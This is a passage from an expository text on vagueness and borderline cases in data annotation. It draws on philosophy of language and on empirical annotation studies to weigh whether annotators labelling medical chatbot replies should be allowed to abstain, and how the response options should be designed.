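In region 3, speakers disagree so much that no rule of the language covers the case, and the word is undefined there. In region 2, a rule that covers the case might belong to the language, or it might be a standard that speakers choose to adopt, and nobody can establish which. So we cannot correctly say that a region 2 reply is determinately advice, determinately not advice, or undefined.

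Soames calls "determinately bald" "weakly partial", meaning that for some people no amount of information would justify either applying the phrase or denying it. He shows that we can't make the stronger claim that the phrase is undefined in region 2, as "bald" is in region 3. Calling a word undefined for someone means that its rules don't settle whether it applies. But the rules for "determinately determinately bald" give the same results as the rules for "determinately bald", so saying that the rules don't settle whether someone is determinately bald amounts to saying that the person is not determinately bald, which Soames has already declined to say.

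This only moves the sharp line. Soames calls the cases in regions 2 and 4 "superundefined". Every case then seems to be one where "bald" applies, does not apply, is undefined or is superundefined. Someone is "superdeterminately bald" if they belong to none of the last three groups. That phrase has a sharp boundary, and the sorites paradox returns for it. A man with no hair is superdeterminately bald, and one more hair can't make the difference, so everyone is superdeterminately bald.

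Soames accepts the line and argues that we should not expect speakers to notice it. It falls between regions 1 and 2, and people on both sides of it can always correctly be called bald. The only difference is that the rules require this verdict in region 1, whereas in region 2 we cannot say whether the rules require it or the speaker has chosen it. Speakers need to track truth and falsity, but not this difference. Soames admits that he can't explain how ordinary usage produces such a fine line, and says that every theory of vague terms faces the same puzzle.

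The defence suits conversation better than labelling. Someone who calls a friend bald never has to ask whether the rules for using the word left any choice, but an annotator with an abstain button has to ask almost exactly that about every reply. If Soames is right that ordinary competence does not include the ability to tell, a team should expect annotators who agree about what counts as advice to disagree about when to abstain.

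### Shapiro and Bobzien: who counts as competent

Bobzien's *In defense of true higher-order vagueness* examines Shapiro's claim that apparent vagueness about which cases are borderline is ordinary vagueness in the phrase "competent speaker". On one of his definitions, a man is borderline bald if at least one competent speaker would judge him bald and at least one would judge him not bald. The number of hairs on his head isn't vague, so Shapiro argues that if it is unclear whether he is borderline, it must be unclear who is competent.

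Labelling teams often face this situation. Suppose nine of ten annotators mark a reply "advice" and the tenth marks it "not advice". If the tenth annotator understands the rule, the reply is borderline; otherwise, it may be a clear case of advice. The team therefore has to find out whether that annotator understands the rule before it can classify the reply.

Bobzien argues that the item still matters. Both "child" and "child*" have borderline cases, but it is clear who is a borderline child* (anyone aged sixteen or seventeen) and unclear who is a borderline child. Both phrases contain the word "borderline", with whatever it implies about competent speakers, so the difference must come from "child".

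She adds that even if "competent speaker" were the only vague part of the definition, its vagueness would not guarantee that "borderline bald" is vague. For example, "tall" is the only vague part of "tall and more than six feet high", but in a group where everyone who is borderline tall is under six feet, the whole phrase has no borderline cases.

Her objection most relevant to annotation is that Shapiro's view brings in a second, unrelated test. If Jude doubts whether Judy is a competent judge of baldness, then on Shapiro's view that doubt alone could make it doubtful whether Baldwin is a borderline case, even when every competent speaker, Judy included, agrees about Baldwin and the men on either side of him in the row.

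Bobzien keeps Shapiro's definition and applies it to itself. A man is a doubtful borderline case if one competent speaker would judge that competent speakers disagree about him, and another would judge that they do not. A team could use this almost unchanged by asking annotators, after each verdict, whether they expect other trained annotators to disagree. If their answers conflict for a reply, that reply is probably near the edge of the unassigned range.

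Bobzien describes two policies for judges whose competence is disputed. One counts everyone who is in fact competent, whatever others think of them, and the other excludes anyone whose competence the best-qualified judges disagree about. The first is hard to apply without an independent check, so a team might test annotators on clear cases before labelling starts and then keep the panel fixed. Neither policy permits excluding someone for their verdict on a borderline item. Bobzien notes that on Shapiro's own view a competent speaker could legitimately go either way on such an item, so the verdict can't be evidence of incompetence. If a team dropped the tenth annotator for disagreeing, the reply would look clear only because the team had removed the evidence that it was borderline.

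A team can also only sample competent speakers, so the result of the "at least one on each side" test depends on how many it asks. Suppose 5% of competent annotators would mark a certain reply "not advice". Three annotators chosen at random will split over it about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³), and twenty will split about 64% of the time. So a panel of twenty will usually put the reply in the unassigned range, while a panel of three usually won't.

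### What people do along a graded series

If each verdict also covers the next patch that looks the same, as Soames holds, then people who judge patches in order should be slow to change their answer. Someone who starts at the blue end of a row should call more patches "blue" than someone who starts at the green end. This persistence is called hysteresis.

Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley, in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for hysteresis in two studies. Participants classified coloured squares that changed gradually between green and blue, or between yellow and orange. One task asked them to choose between two colour names and another asked for yes or no. In both tasks the researchers found the opposite of hysteresis. Participants left the first colour early, so they tended to call a square near the middle "blue" if they had started from green squares and "green"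 if they had started from blue ones.

This counts against a simple reading of Soames, but he can reply that his rule covers only patches that look the same when a speaker compares them side by side, and holds only other things being equal. Someone judging squares in sequence may be changing the standard each time, which he allows. With this reply, however, his account no longer predicts which way the order will shift people's judgments.

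In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier found that people readily accept that a man of middling height is neither tall nor not tall. They take this to support theories on which some cases fall into a gap, against an earlier experimental paper that explained vagueness as ignorance. But people also readily accept that the same man is tall and not tall, and on a simple gap theory that description should be no better than "neither". Alxatib and Pelletier therefore combine supervaluationism, on which a statement is true if it holds on every way of making the word precise, with a counterpart on which it need hold on only one. Annotators who choose "both" may therefore see an item the same way as those who choose "neither", and offering the two as separate options could split one borderline range in two.

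The range also has no standard width. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026), people named shades of green, red and yellow in their own words, in more than one language. Their answers matched the expected colour 65.55% of the time for green, 45.87% for red and 39.06% for yellow. These figures overstate the doubt, since someone who calls a yellow "mustard" may be sure of the colour and just naming it more exactly.

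*Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories* (2026) uses membership curves, which give each hue a degree from 0 to 1 of belonging to a colour, and places the border between neighbouring colours where their curves cross 0.5. Green covers a much wider range of hues than yellow, and neighbouring colours overlap unevenly. So a team that leaves a fixed margin unassigned, such as every item scored between 0.4 and 0.6, may capture most of the doubtful cases for one label and few for another. The researchers chose the 0.5 cutoff, and a different one would move the borders.

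### Agreement on the direction of a verdict but not on when to give one

The clearest measurement of disagreement at this second border comes from language models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models what they would do in 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others and assisted dying. The models answered in free text, in 21 configurations. Two judge models from different families then recorded whether each answer chose the course with the better overall consequences, chose the course that kept to a moral rule, or made no clear commitment.

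The judges agreed on 99.30% of the answers that both scored. They always agreed on the side in the 22,471 answers where both found a commitment. All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer committed to a side at all. Swapping the order of the judge's options, relabelling them or repeating the judgement never reversed a committed verdict, but the border between committing and not committing was still sensitive to the judge.

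The overall agreement rate of 99.30% hides how unreliable the third category is. Huang collected 23,035 answers, and in at most 564 of them did one or both judges fail to find a commitment. The 159 disputes make up at least 28% of these, so more than a quarter of a team's abstentions could depend on which judge it used.

The study can't show that human annotators behave this way. Huang was the only human who took part, coding a set of hard cases without seeing the judges' verdicts, and one judge family came from the same provider as several of the models under test. The judges also had an easy task. They were reading decisions that models had already made, and at least one version of the instructions told the model it had to decide, so the judges were unlikely to reach opposite readings. People who label hate speech do take opposite sides, as the annotators with overlapping highlights did.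 Huang's result does fit Soames's suggestion that people can be good at the main distinction but poor at saying when it no longer applies.

Huang's yes-or-no questions add a way of locating doubtful items. Huang asked the same question in forms that differed only in presentation, such as which answer came first, and modelled the chance of choosing one side as

p = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is how strongly the model leans to that side, from −1 to 1, m is the push from the presentation, and s is how gradually the answers change as the leaning changes. Take m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, as an illustration. For a dilemma on which the model has no leaning (θ = 0), changing the presentation moves the probability from 38% to 62%. For one with a strong leaning (θ = 0.8), it moves it only from 97% to 99%. Irrelevant changes make a large difference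 to undecided items and almost none to settled ones, so an item whose label changes when only the presentation changes is probably borderline. The converse is less safe, because a labeller may be so decisive that even items close to its tipping point look stable.

### Finding the range in a labelling project

A team can use these effects to find out roughly which items are borderline.

**Anchor examples** are items with a verdict fixed in advance, which annotators consult as they work. A useful set has clear cases of each label and a few items that the team has agreed to leave unassigned. Annotators learn the rule from them much as a child learns "blue" from samples. If the team has one anchor for "advice" and another for "unassigned", some replies will fall between them. Adding an anchor in the middle splits that gap into two smaller ones, and Sainsbury's argument applies to each. Anchors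 near the edge are therefore worth adding only where annotators keep disagreeing. If the contrast effect with coloured squares carries over to text, which remains to be tested, showing only the "advice" anchor would make the next reply look less like advice than it is. Showing both anchors together is an easy precaution.

Randomised order gives each annotator the items in a different sequence. The previous item may still affect each verdict, but it no longer pushes all annotators the same way on the same reply. A team can also use order deliberately on a small subset. Suppose it ranks 20 replies from least to most like advice. Working up from reply 1, an annotator first says "advice" at reply 9. Working down from reply 20 on another day, the same annotator first says "not advice" at reply 12. Replies 9 to 12 have received both verdicts, so they are the best available estimate of that annotator's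 borderline range. As with the test Soames proposed in 2017, another round could add reply 8 or 13.

Labelling the same item repeatedly shows how stable a verdict is. Repeats by the same annotator reveal wavering, and repeats by different annotators reveal disagreement between people who may each be sure. The team still has to choose how much agreement is enough to assign a label. For example, it might leave a reply unassigned unless at least nine of ten annotators agree. If 90% of all competent annotators would call a certain reply advice, ten of them chosen at random will still leave it unassigned about 26% of the time. With 100 annotators and a cut-off of more than 80 in agreement, the figure falls to about 0.2%. More labels reduce the doubt that comes from sampling, but they can't show that 80% was the right cut-off, and a reply on which almost exactly 80% of people agree will still land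 on either side by chance.

Rayo gives an example of choosing under those conditions. A dying witness has said that the murderer is bald, and the police line-up contains 2,001 men, the first with no hair and each of the others with 100 hairs more than the man before. You have to excuse some of them. It would be wrong to excuse a man and keep a hairier one. You also want to excuse enough men to help the police, without releasing the murderer. Exactly where you stop is arbitrary, because any reason for excusing one man is about as good a reason for excusing the man next to him, but some stopping places are plainly better than others.

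Similarly, a team setting a cut-off weighs the work of reviewing too many replies against the risk of trusting doubtful labels. It can then try a second cut-off to see how much the choice matters. Suppose one cut-off leaves 80 of the 1,000 replies unassigned and the other leaves 130. If the company would make the same decision about its chatbot either way, it doesn't need a more exact cut-off.

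## Deciding whether to let annotators abstain

A team that knows roughly where its borderline cases lie still has to decide whether annotators may leave them blank. The argument for allowing it is that a forced verdict can hide information the team needs. Most objections concern what happens to the blanks afterwards.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They call such answers non-attitudes and attribute them to people's wish to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They cite Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey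 sharply changes the distribution of answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets with scores from 0 to 100: PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they scored how harmful prompts were. They compared the scores one person gave to two very similar items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs of prompts behind it differ in meaning, so that one prompt deserves a higher score than the other. Where the prompts differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired scores were still more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

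The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, compared with 20% of all pairs. Both figures can hold only if the more inconsistent half of the annotators supplied at most about 35% of the pairs, so the median depends heavily on people with few pairs each.

In 44 PRISM cases, the same person scored an identical prompt and response more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers read each case and classed 25 as non-attitudes, such as an exchange of greetings that one annotator scored 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, when a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person scored its answer 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like mistakes about the task, and one looked like a real preference that had not settled.

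An abstain option might have caught the inconsistency on the greetings, if the annotator was willing to admit having no view. It would probably have missed it on the role-model answer, because that annotator seems to have had a view each time. So even by the researchers' own classification, abstention would address only part of the inconsistency.

Unstable answers in PluriHarms didn't cancel out, because the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The 18.6% isn't an estimate of what an abstain button would change, because removing people is different from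 letting them abstain on particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. They also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so recruiting different people is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Who makes the policy

When the company forces a verdict on the paracetamol reply, the annotator has to decide how far the ban on individual advice reaches, and the company may never find out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe four harms that arise when a language model acting as judge must give a verdict on a case its rubric leaves open. Each has a counterpart for human annotators.

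| Harm | What goes wrong | With the paracetamol reply |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement of interpretive authority | The power to settle a meaning leaves the people who answer for it | A crowdworker sets the reach of the company's medical policy |
| Deliberative closure | Nobody thinks the hard case through, although hard cases are how people improve their categories | The policy team never discusses replies about "people on your tablets" |
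| Normative smuggling | A value judgement looks like a plain application of the rubric | "Not advice" looks like a fact about the reply, though the annotator was weighing helpfulness against risk |
| Loss of residuals | The poor fit between the case and the categories disappears from the record | The spreadsheet gains one more ordinary "not advice" |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate the last harm with an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". Some passages in the Bible allude to such acts. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show the librarian that the Bible was a close call.

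They give three reasons for worrying more about language models than about people. One model answers a huge number of questions, its users tend to treat the answer as final, and human institutions usually have procedures for challenging a ruling. The scale argument is weaker for human annotators, because different people will resolve the same doubt differently. The procedure argument applies fully to human annotators, because a label comes without reasons and nobody can appeal against it.

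Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful, and they object only when that leads to one of the listed harms. A team that labels replies as "formal" or "informal" can usually accept its annotators' guesses. For the medical policy, abstentions are themselves useful, because a cluster of them can show the company which sentence to rewrite. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar approach in a moderation system that applies several paraphrases of one policy to each post and returns the post to the policymakers when the verdicts conflict.

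### Why a team might insist on a verdict

The most obvious objection to abstention is that the deployed system still has to act. The chatbot either sends the paracetamol reply or doesn't, even if the training example was left blank. If nobody rules on the blanks, a classifier trained on the clear cases will still score such replies by extending whatever pattern it learned from those cases. The outcome then depends on how the classifier happens to generalise rather than on the judgement of an annotator who had at least read the rule. This is a serious objection to abstention without adjudication, but a weak one if someone does rule on the blanks.

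Abstention also leaves fewer labels near the border, where a classifier may need them most, and it can waste money. Teams often save money by sending annotators only the items that a classifier finds hardest. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* simulated an annotator who is much more likely to abstain on such items. Methods that simply requested the hardest items got labels for only about 20% of their requests, compared with about 40% for methods that allowed for abstentions. The researchers chose the abstention rates for the simulation. The people who sorted consumer complaints still labelled 83% of the hardest tenth, so a real project would probably lose far fewer labels.

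The other worry is that annotators will choose "unsure" to avoid reading. Survey researchers call it satisficing when people settle for the first acceptable answer to save effort. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that an "unsure" option does not encourage this, but it relies on earlier research for the claim. Its own annotators identified digits in images, and the study excluded anyone who failed a single attention check.

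*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the source of the consumer complaints data, provides more direct evidence. Its crowdworkers also sorted news articles by topic and film plots by genre. They could enter 0 if they were unsure, and the researchers checked only that every entry was a valid category or 0, so little stopped anyone from entering 0 for a whole page. On average, workers entered 0 for 3.4% of the news articles, 7.9% of the complaints and 3.0% of the film plots.

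Accuracy against the reference labels was 74%, 79% and 57%. On the film plots, workers disagreed with the reference far more often than they said they were unsure. Some of this disagreement may come from flaws in the reference labels, since a film can be both a comedy and a drama, and all ten workers disagreed with the reference on 89 of the 3,000 news articles. Even so, these workers abstained too rarely to have been using the option to avoid work. One possible reason is that unskilled annotators tend to overestimate their skill, according to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which also notes that annotators' confidence ratings are usually reliable.

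Forced choice doesn't prevent laziness. A bored annotator can tick "not advice" a hundred times, which is harder to spot than a hundred blanks. The simplest check is to mix in some clear items. An annotator who abstains on "Take 400 mg now" is skipping or has misunderstood the rule, and the team should know about either problem.

### One label or ten

Forced verdicts hide less disagreement when more people label each item. If half of all competent annotators would call the paracetamol reply advice, a single forced label is equally likely to be "advice" or "not advice", and either label will make the reply look clear. Ten forced labels from randomly chosen annotators estimate the true share with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 0.16. Between three and seven of the ten will say "advice" about 89% of the time, and all ten will agree only about once in 500. Ten labels are therefore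 usually enough to distinguish a split reply from a clear one, though not a 50% split from a 65% one.

A single label per reply is enough if the company only wants a total. If annotators are evenly split on each of 100 replies and a different randomly chosen annotator labels each one, about 50 will be labelled "advice", give or take 5. That total is a fair estimate of how annotators in general would vote, although the label on any particular reply is no better than a coin toss. If one person labels all 100, the total mostly reflects how readily that person calls a reply advice.

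A project with ten labels per item therefore has less need of an abstain option, but still has some. An even split, like a soft label, doesn't show whether annotators were unsure or firmly disagreed. Unsure annotators may also all resolve their doubts the same way. If all ten think "better safe than sorry" and mark the reply "advice", a borderline case looks clear, and hiring ten more annotators won't fix that.

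Allowing abstention changes what the ten labels estimate. If annotators lean equally towards "advice" and "not advice", but a third of those who lean towards "not advice" abstain, 60% of the remaining verdicts will be "advice". A team that allows abstention should therefore record the blanks as a third count and avoid reporting only the share among those who answered.

Abstention works well when each item has several labellers, because the others can still label it. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) tested this with small programs that each label items by their own rule. Letting the programs abstain raised the accuracy of the combined labels by 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points on three datasets, and every item still received a label. This is weak evidence of how people will use the option, because programs don't get bored or overconfident,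 but a human guess does the same damage to a vote. Totakura and colleagues found that methods that collected several workers' labels for an item tended to do better than methods that looked for the single best worker, though no method was best on every dataset.

Few projects can afford ten labels for every item. Collecting one label per item and sending only the abstentions for further review is cheaper, but at the abstention rates in the complaints data, one annotator would flag only about 17 of the 100 borderline medicine replies. If two annotators label each item and any abstention or disagreement triggers a review, about 66 would be flagged, assuming that labels on the borderline replies split evenly and the annotators judge independently. About 83 of the 900 clear replies would also go to review because an annotator abstained or made a mistake, assuming each mislabels 2% of them. That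 makes about 150 reviews, for twice the labelling cost.

### Who is entitled to decide

The arguments so far assume that someone else has a better claim than the annotator to settle a borderline case. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives a way to check this by distinguishing three roles that annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), i.e. training against a reward model. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence role, they give the designers relevant information about the facts or the community's views. In the authority role, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects.

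Coyne recommends the evidence role for annotators where a standard holds whatever anyone thinks, as with a medicine dose, and where a community's views make up the standard, as with offensiveness. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, he thinks only extension or authority makes sense. He argues that a lone annotator has no authority, because authority needs a random or representative group and the designers' consent. So when a single crowdworker is forced to label such a case, the label can only be a guess at what the company wants, and the company has no reason to keep a guess it disagrees with.

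The table applies Coyne's roles to abstention, with questions that the company might ask about the paracetamol reply.

| Role | Question | What an abstention shows | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this reply break our policy? | The instructions don't tell the annotator what the company wants | The owner of the policy |
| Evidence about facts | Can ibuprofen raise blood pressure? | This annotator doesn't know | Someone who does, such as a pharmacist |
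| Evidence about community views | Would most patients take this as personal advice? | The annotator has no view of what patients think | Nobody, and the team reports the share of abstentions |
| Authority | Should the chatbot be allowed to send this? | A member of the panel declines to vote | The panel, under a rule fixed before the vote |

Abstention is easiest to justify in the extension role. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. A labeller who posted a question there was abstaining until someone replied.

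In the evidence role, the same chat room can bias the labels. Coyne points out that Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but also ran a channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed the researchers' judgement into the workers'. Coyne accepts that this may have been necessary in practice. But if a company wants to learn what patients think and rules on every doubtful item itself, the labels on those items will reflect the company's opinion rather than the patients'.

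The authority role is the most demanding. A company might announce that a representative panel decides what its chatbot may say, then settle the panel's abstentions itself. It would keep control of the hardest cases while seeming to share responsibility for them. Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for this kind of mismatch between the public description of a process and the process itself.

Many projects never tell annotators which role they have. InstructGPT's labellers had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a labeller could take this to mean company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Abstentions in such a project will reflect the same mix of interpretations as the verdicts. Coyne recommends asking separate questions, and the medical example shows why. An annotator who leaves the paracetamol reply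 blank may be unsure about the policy or about the pharmacology, and those doubts should go to different people.

### What vague laws delegate

Legislators also decide whether to settle hard cases themselves or leave them to others. Soames has argued that vague wording in a law can be useful because it passes hard cases to judges, who see the facts of each one. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, describes Soames's example of an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. The council may have passed it to reduce pollution or to ease overcrowding on the paths. If "vehicle" is undefined for skateboards, as Soames holds, the existing law doesn't settle whether they are banned, and a judge can look to its purpose. The judge would allow skateboards if the purpose was to reduce pollution, since they don't pollute, but ban them if it was to ease overcrowding, since they add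 to it.

Soames claims that epistemicists can't explain this benefit. On their view, a skateboard already either is or isn't a vehicle, and a judge faithful to the law should give the answer more likely to be correct. Soames thinks the council's purpose doesn't change this answer, since a skateboard is more like a car than like the things that are clearly not vehicles. Silk replies that epistemicists take a word's hidden border to depend on how people use it, which may include their purposes in using it. The council's purpose would then be evidence of where the border lies, and different purposes could justify different verdicts. If Silk is right, a judge should ask what the rule is for, whichever theory is correct.

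Silk's reply seems to show that the value of delegation doesn't depend on the theory of vagueness. It does depend on whether the person given the hard case is equipped to decide it. A judge usually knows the purpose of the law, hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review. An annotator with a one-line rule has none of this. If the company banned individual medical advice to protect users from harmful suggestions, an annotator might pass the paracetamol reply, which steers the user away from ibuprofen. If it wanted to avoid seeming to act as a doctor, the same reply is a problem. Telling annotators the purpose makes delegation to them more reasonable, but there is still no one to review their decisions.

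Courts can also abstain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that American courts have doctrines that let them postpone a ruling that would close a live controversy too early. The case doesn't vanish, because the parties know the court left the question open.

### A decision procedure

A team can work through four questions, in this order.

1. **Which role do the annotators have?** If they are a sample of public opinion or a panel with authority, offer a way to give no view and report how many people use it, but don't let the company fill in the answers. If they extend the company's policy or supply facts, abstention is worth having provided that the remaining questions support it. This step fails if one question mixes two roles, so split the question first.
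2. **Will someone rule on the blanks?** If so, give that person a deadline and a record to fill in. If not, use forced choice with several labels per item, or have the policy's owner write a default such as "when in doubt, mark as advice". A default keeps the policy decision away from annotators, but it hides which items were doubtful unless they can flag them.
3. **How many labels will each item get?** With one, abstention is the only sign of doubt, so allow it. With two or three, review both abstentions and disagreements. With about ten, forced choice is usually acceptable, because the split will show. The exception is a factual question, where ten guesses by people who don't know the answer are no substitute for an expert.
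4. **What does a wrong label cost?** Here "wrong" means a label that the policy's owner would overturn. Allow abstention if the labels it corrects are worth more than the reviews.

The last comparison depends on whether annotators abstain on the right items. The single annotator leaves 17 borderline and 25 clear replies blank, and at £2 each, the 42 reviews cost £84. If the policy's owner would have overturned half of the forced labels on the borderline replies and 2% of those on the clear ones, the reviews correct about nine labels. Abstention then saves money if a wrong label costs the company more than about £9. If the annotator had abstained only on the borderline replies, the threshold would be £4.

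*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a workable way to adjudicate disagreements. Two annotators independently labelled the sentiment of each comment about the July uprising in Bangladesh. If they agreed, their label stood; otherwise a senior validator decided, and a small panel took the difficult cases. The team logged both original labels, the annotators' confidence, the validator's decision and the final label, so anyone who reuses the data can see which labels were disputed.

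The medicine company's annotators extend its own policy, and a wrong label could let harmful replies through, so the company should allow abstention if its policy lead has time to rule on the replies sent to her. With two labels per reply, she would get about 150 replies, which would take her roughly five hours at two minutes each. She should add each ruling on a new kind of reply to the instructions so that later annotators can follow it. If she doesn't have time, the company should have several people label each reply and not let them abstain, because nobody would review the replies left blank.

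## Choosing the response options and instructions

The medicine company has decided to let its annotators abstain, so it now has to design a screen that gives them a way to record doubt. If that is a button marked "unsure", the instructions need to explain it, or each annotator will decide for themselves what it means.

### What each format records

The simplest design adds one "unsure" option to the labels. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Know What Not To Know* to find ambiguous items. They asked 30 crowdworkers whether phrases written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket, and offered "don't know / unsure" as a third answer. For the phrase "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", 63% of the workers chose the third answer. The researchers used the five laptop phrases and five jacket phrases with the highest shares of "unsure" answers as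 their ambiguous set.

One button was enough there because everyone who hesitated was unsure what the shopper wanted to buy. Annotators may hesitate over the paracetamol reply for different reasons. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates tasks that give too little context from tasks with a poorly defined concept. Annotators can report which problem they have if each reason has its own option, such as "the rule doesn't settle this", "I need to see more of the conversation" and "I don't know enough about the medicine".

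The drawback is that annotators have to work out why they are unsure, and each extra option gives them another distinction to disagree about. A simpler version keeps one abstain button and asks for the reason afterwards. Abstaining then takes longer than giving a verdict, which deters lazy abstentions but also some honest ones.

Comparisons of two responses need their own options. Suppose the user with high blood pressure asks how much ibuprofen to take. In one pair, both responses explain the risk and suggest asking a pharmacist. In another, both recommend a dangerous dose. A single "tie" button records the same answer for both pairs, although the developer would want more responses like the first pair and none like the second. Separate "both good" and "both bad" options distinguish the pairs, but they ask annotators to judge the responses against a standard as well as compare them, so the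 instructions have to define "good". Neither option clearly covers two mediocre responses, or a pair the annotator can't compare.

Annotators use a strength scale to rate how much better the preferred response is. The scale can capture a slight preference that an annotator might otherwise report as a tie, but it doesn't measure how sure the annotator is. Someone may be certain that one poem is slightly better, or suspect that one medical answer is much better without knowing enough to check.

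A confidence rating records how sure the annotator is and keeps a label for every item, so the team can choose a cut-off after seeing the data. However, it works better when the annotator lacks knowledge than when the rule has a gap. An annotator who has studied the rule may be quite certain that the paracetamol reply is borderline, but if she marks it "advice" with low confidence, her response looks the same as that of a colleague who skimmed the reply and guessed.

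An annotator who ticks both "advice" and "not advice" in a response set makes a claim about the reply that "unsure" does not express. However, a response set doesn't show which label the annotator leans towards, and it needs careful wording because people who say that a man of middling height is neither tall nor not tall may be reluctant to tick both.

| Format | Answer to the paracetamol reply or a similar pair | What the team can't learn from it |
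|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Advice" | Whether the annotator had any doubt |
| One "unsure" option | "Unsure" | What the doubt was about, or which way the annotator leaned |
| Options by reason | "The rule doesn't settle this" | Which way the annotator leaned |
| "Both good" and "both bad" | "Both good", for two careful replies | Whether one was slightly better |
| Strength scale | "A is a little better" | How sure the annotator was |
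| Confidence rating | "Advice, 55% sure" | Whether the rule or the annotator's knowledge ran out |
| Response set | "Advice" and "not advice" | Which label the annotator would choose if pressed |

### The same annotators in two formats

Changing the response format can change annotators' judgements as well as the information recorded. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 33 graduate students 720 prompts from an Anthropic dataset, each with two responses. In one task, the students scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or "none", and said whether the difference was small or large. Two students labelled each item, and the same two labelled it in both tasks, at different times.

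In the second task, students had no preference in 20% of cases. They rated the preferred response a little better in 44% and much better in 36%. To compare the tasks, Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each pair of separate scores into a preference, with equal scores counting as "none". The same student's answers in the two tasks matched only 60% of the time. Two different students comparing responses side by side agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format altered the answers about as much as changing the student.

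Most of the mismatches, 28% of all cases, were a preference in one task and no preference in the other. Students preferred opposite responses in only 12% of cases, so the match rises to 88% if "none" counts as compatible with either preference. Huang's judge models also disagreed about whether an answer took a side, but never about which side it took. Some of the mismatch may come from the scale, because a student who finds one response slightly better may still give both a 4.

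Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether the same items were ambiguous in both tasks. They counted an item as ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by at least three points, and the overlap was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A list of borderline items from one format is therefore a poor guide to which items would be borderline in another. A team that plans to change its screen should relabel a sample in the new format before reusing the old list.

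Separate scores show whether tied responses are both good (two 5s) or both bad (two 1s), although the difference is zero in either case. They take more work, because the 720 comparisons became 1,440 scores. Agreement between students was similar in the two tasks, so this study gives no reason to think that side-by-side comparison yields more reliable labels.

### How a rater who accepts several labels picks one

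People and LLM judges can give different forced labels even when they see an item in exactly the same way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, explain this with a model in which a rater, human or machine, first arrives at a response set of one or more labels. If the set contains one label, the rater gives it. If it contains several, the rater gives one of them with a probability that may vary between items and between people and the judge.

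For a yes-or-no question, the model comes down to

share of "yes" answers = a + f × b,

where a is the share of raters who accept only "yes", b is the share who accept both answers, and f is the chance that a rater who accepts both says "yes". In the researchers' own illustration, 30% of raters accept both and are equally likely to give either answer. If another 50% accept only "yes", the forced answers will be 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 65% "yes".

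A team can't tell from the 65% which answers each rater would accept. The same figure would result if 65% of raters accepted only "yes" and the rest only "no", or if everyone accepted both and chose "yes" 65% of the time. Collecting more forced labels makes the estimate of the 65% more precise but doesn't distinguish these cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from the answers only if the task is **fully specified**, meaning that it offers an option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no task becomes fully specified if the team adds "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. An "unsure" button without that instruction isn't enough, because some raters will use it when they lack information.

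With more labels, full specification soon becomes impractical, since even four labels have 15 possible response sets. The physicians who rated urgency for AcuityBench could mark one of four levels or two neighbouring ones, which makes seven options. That is manageable, but it assumes that nobody finds the lowest and highest levels both reasonable for the same patient.

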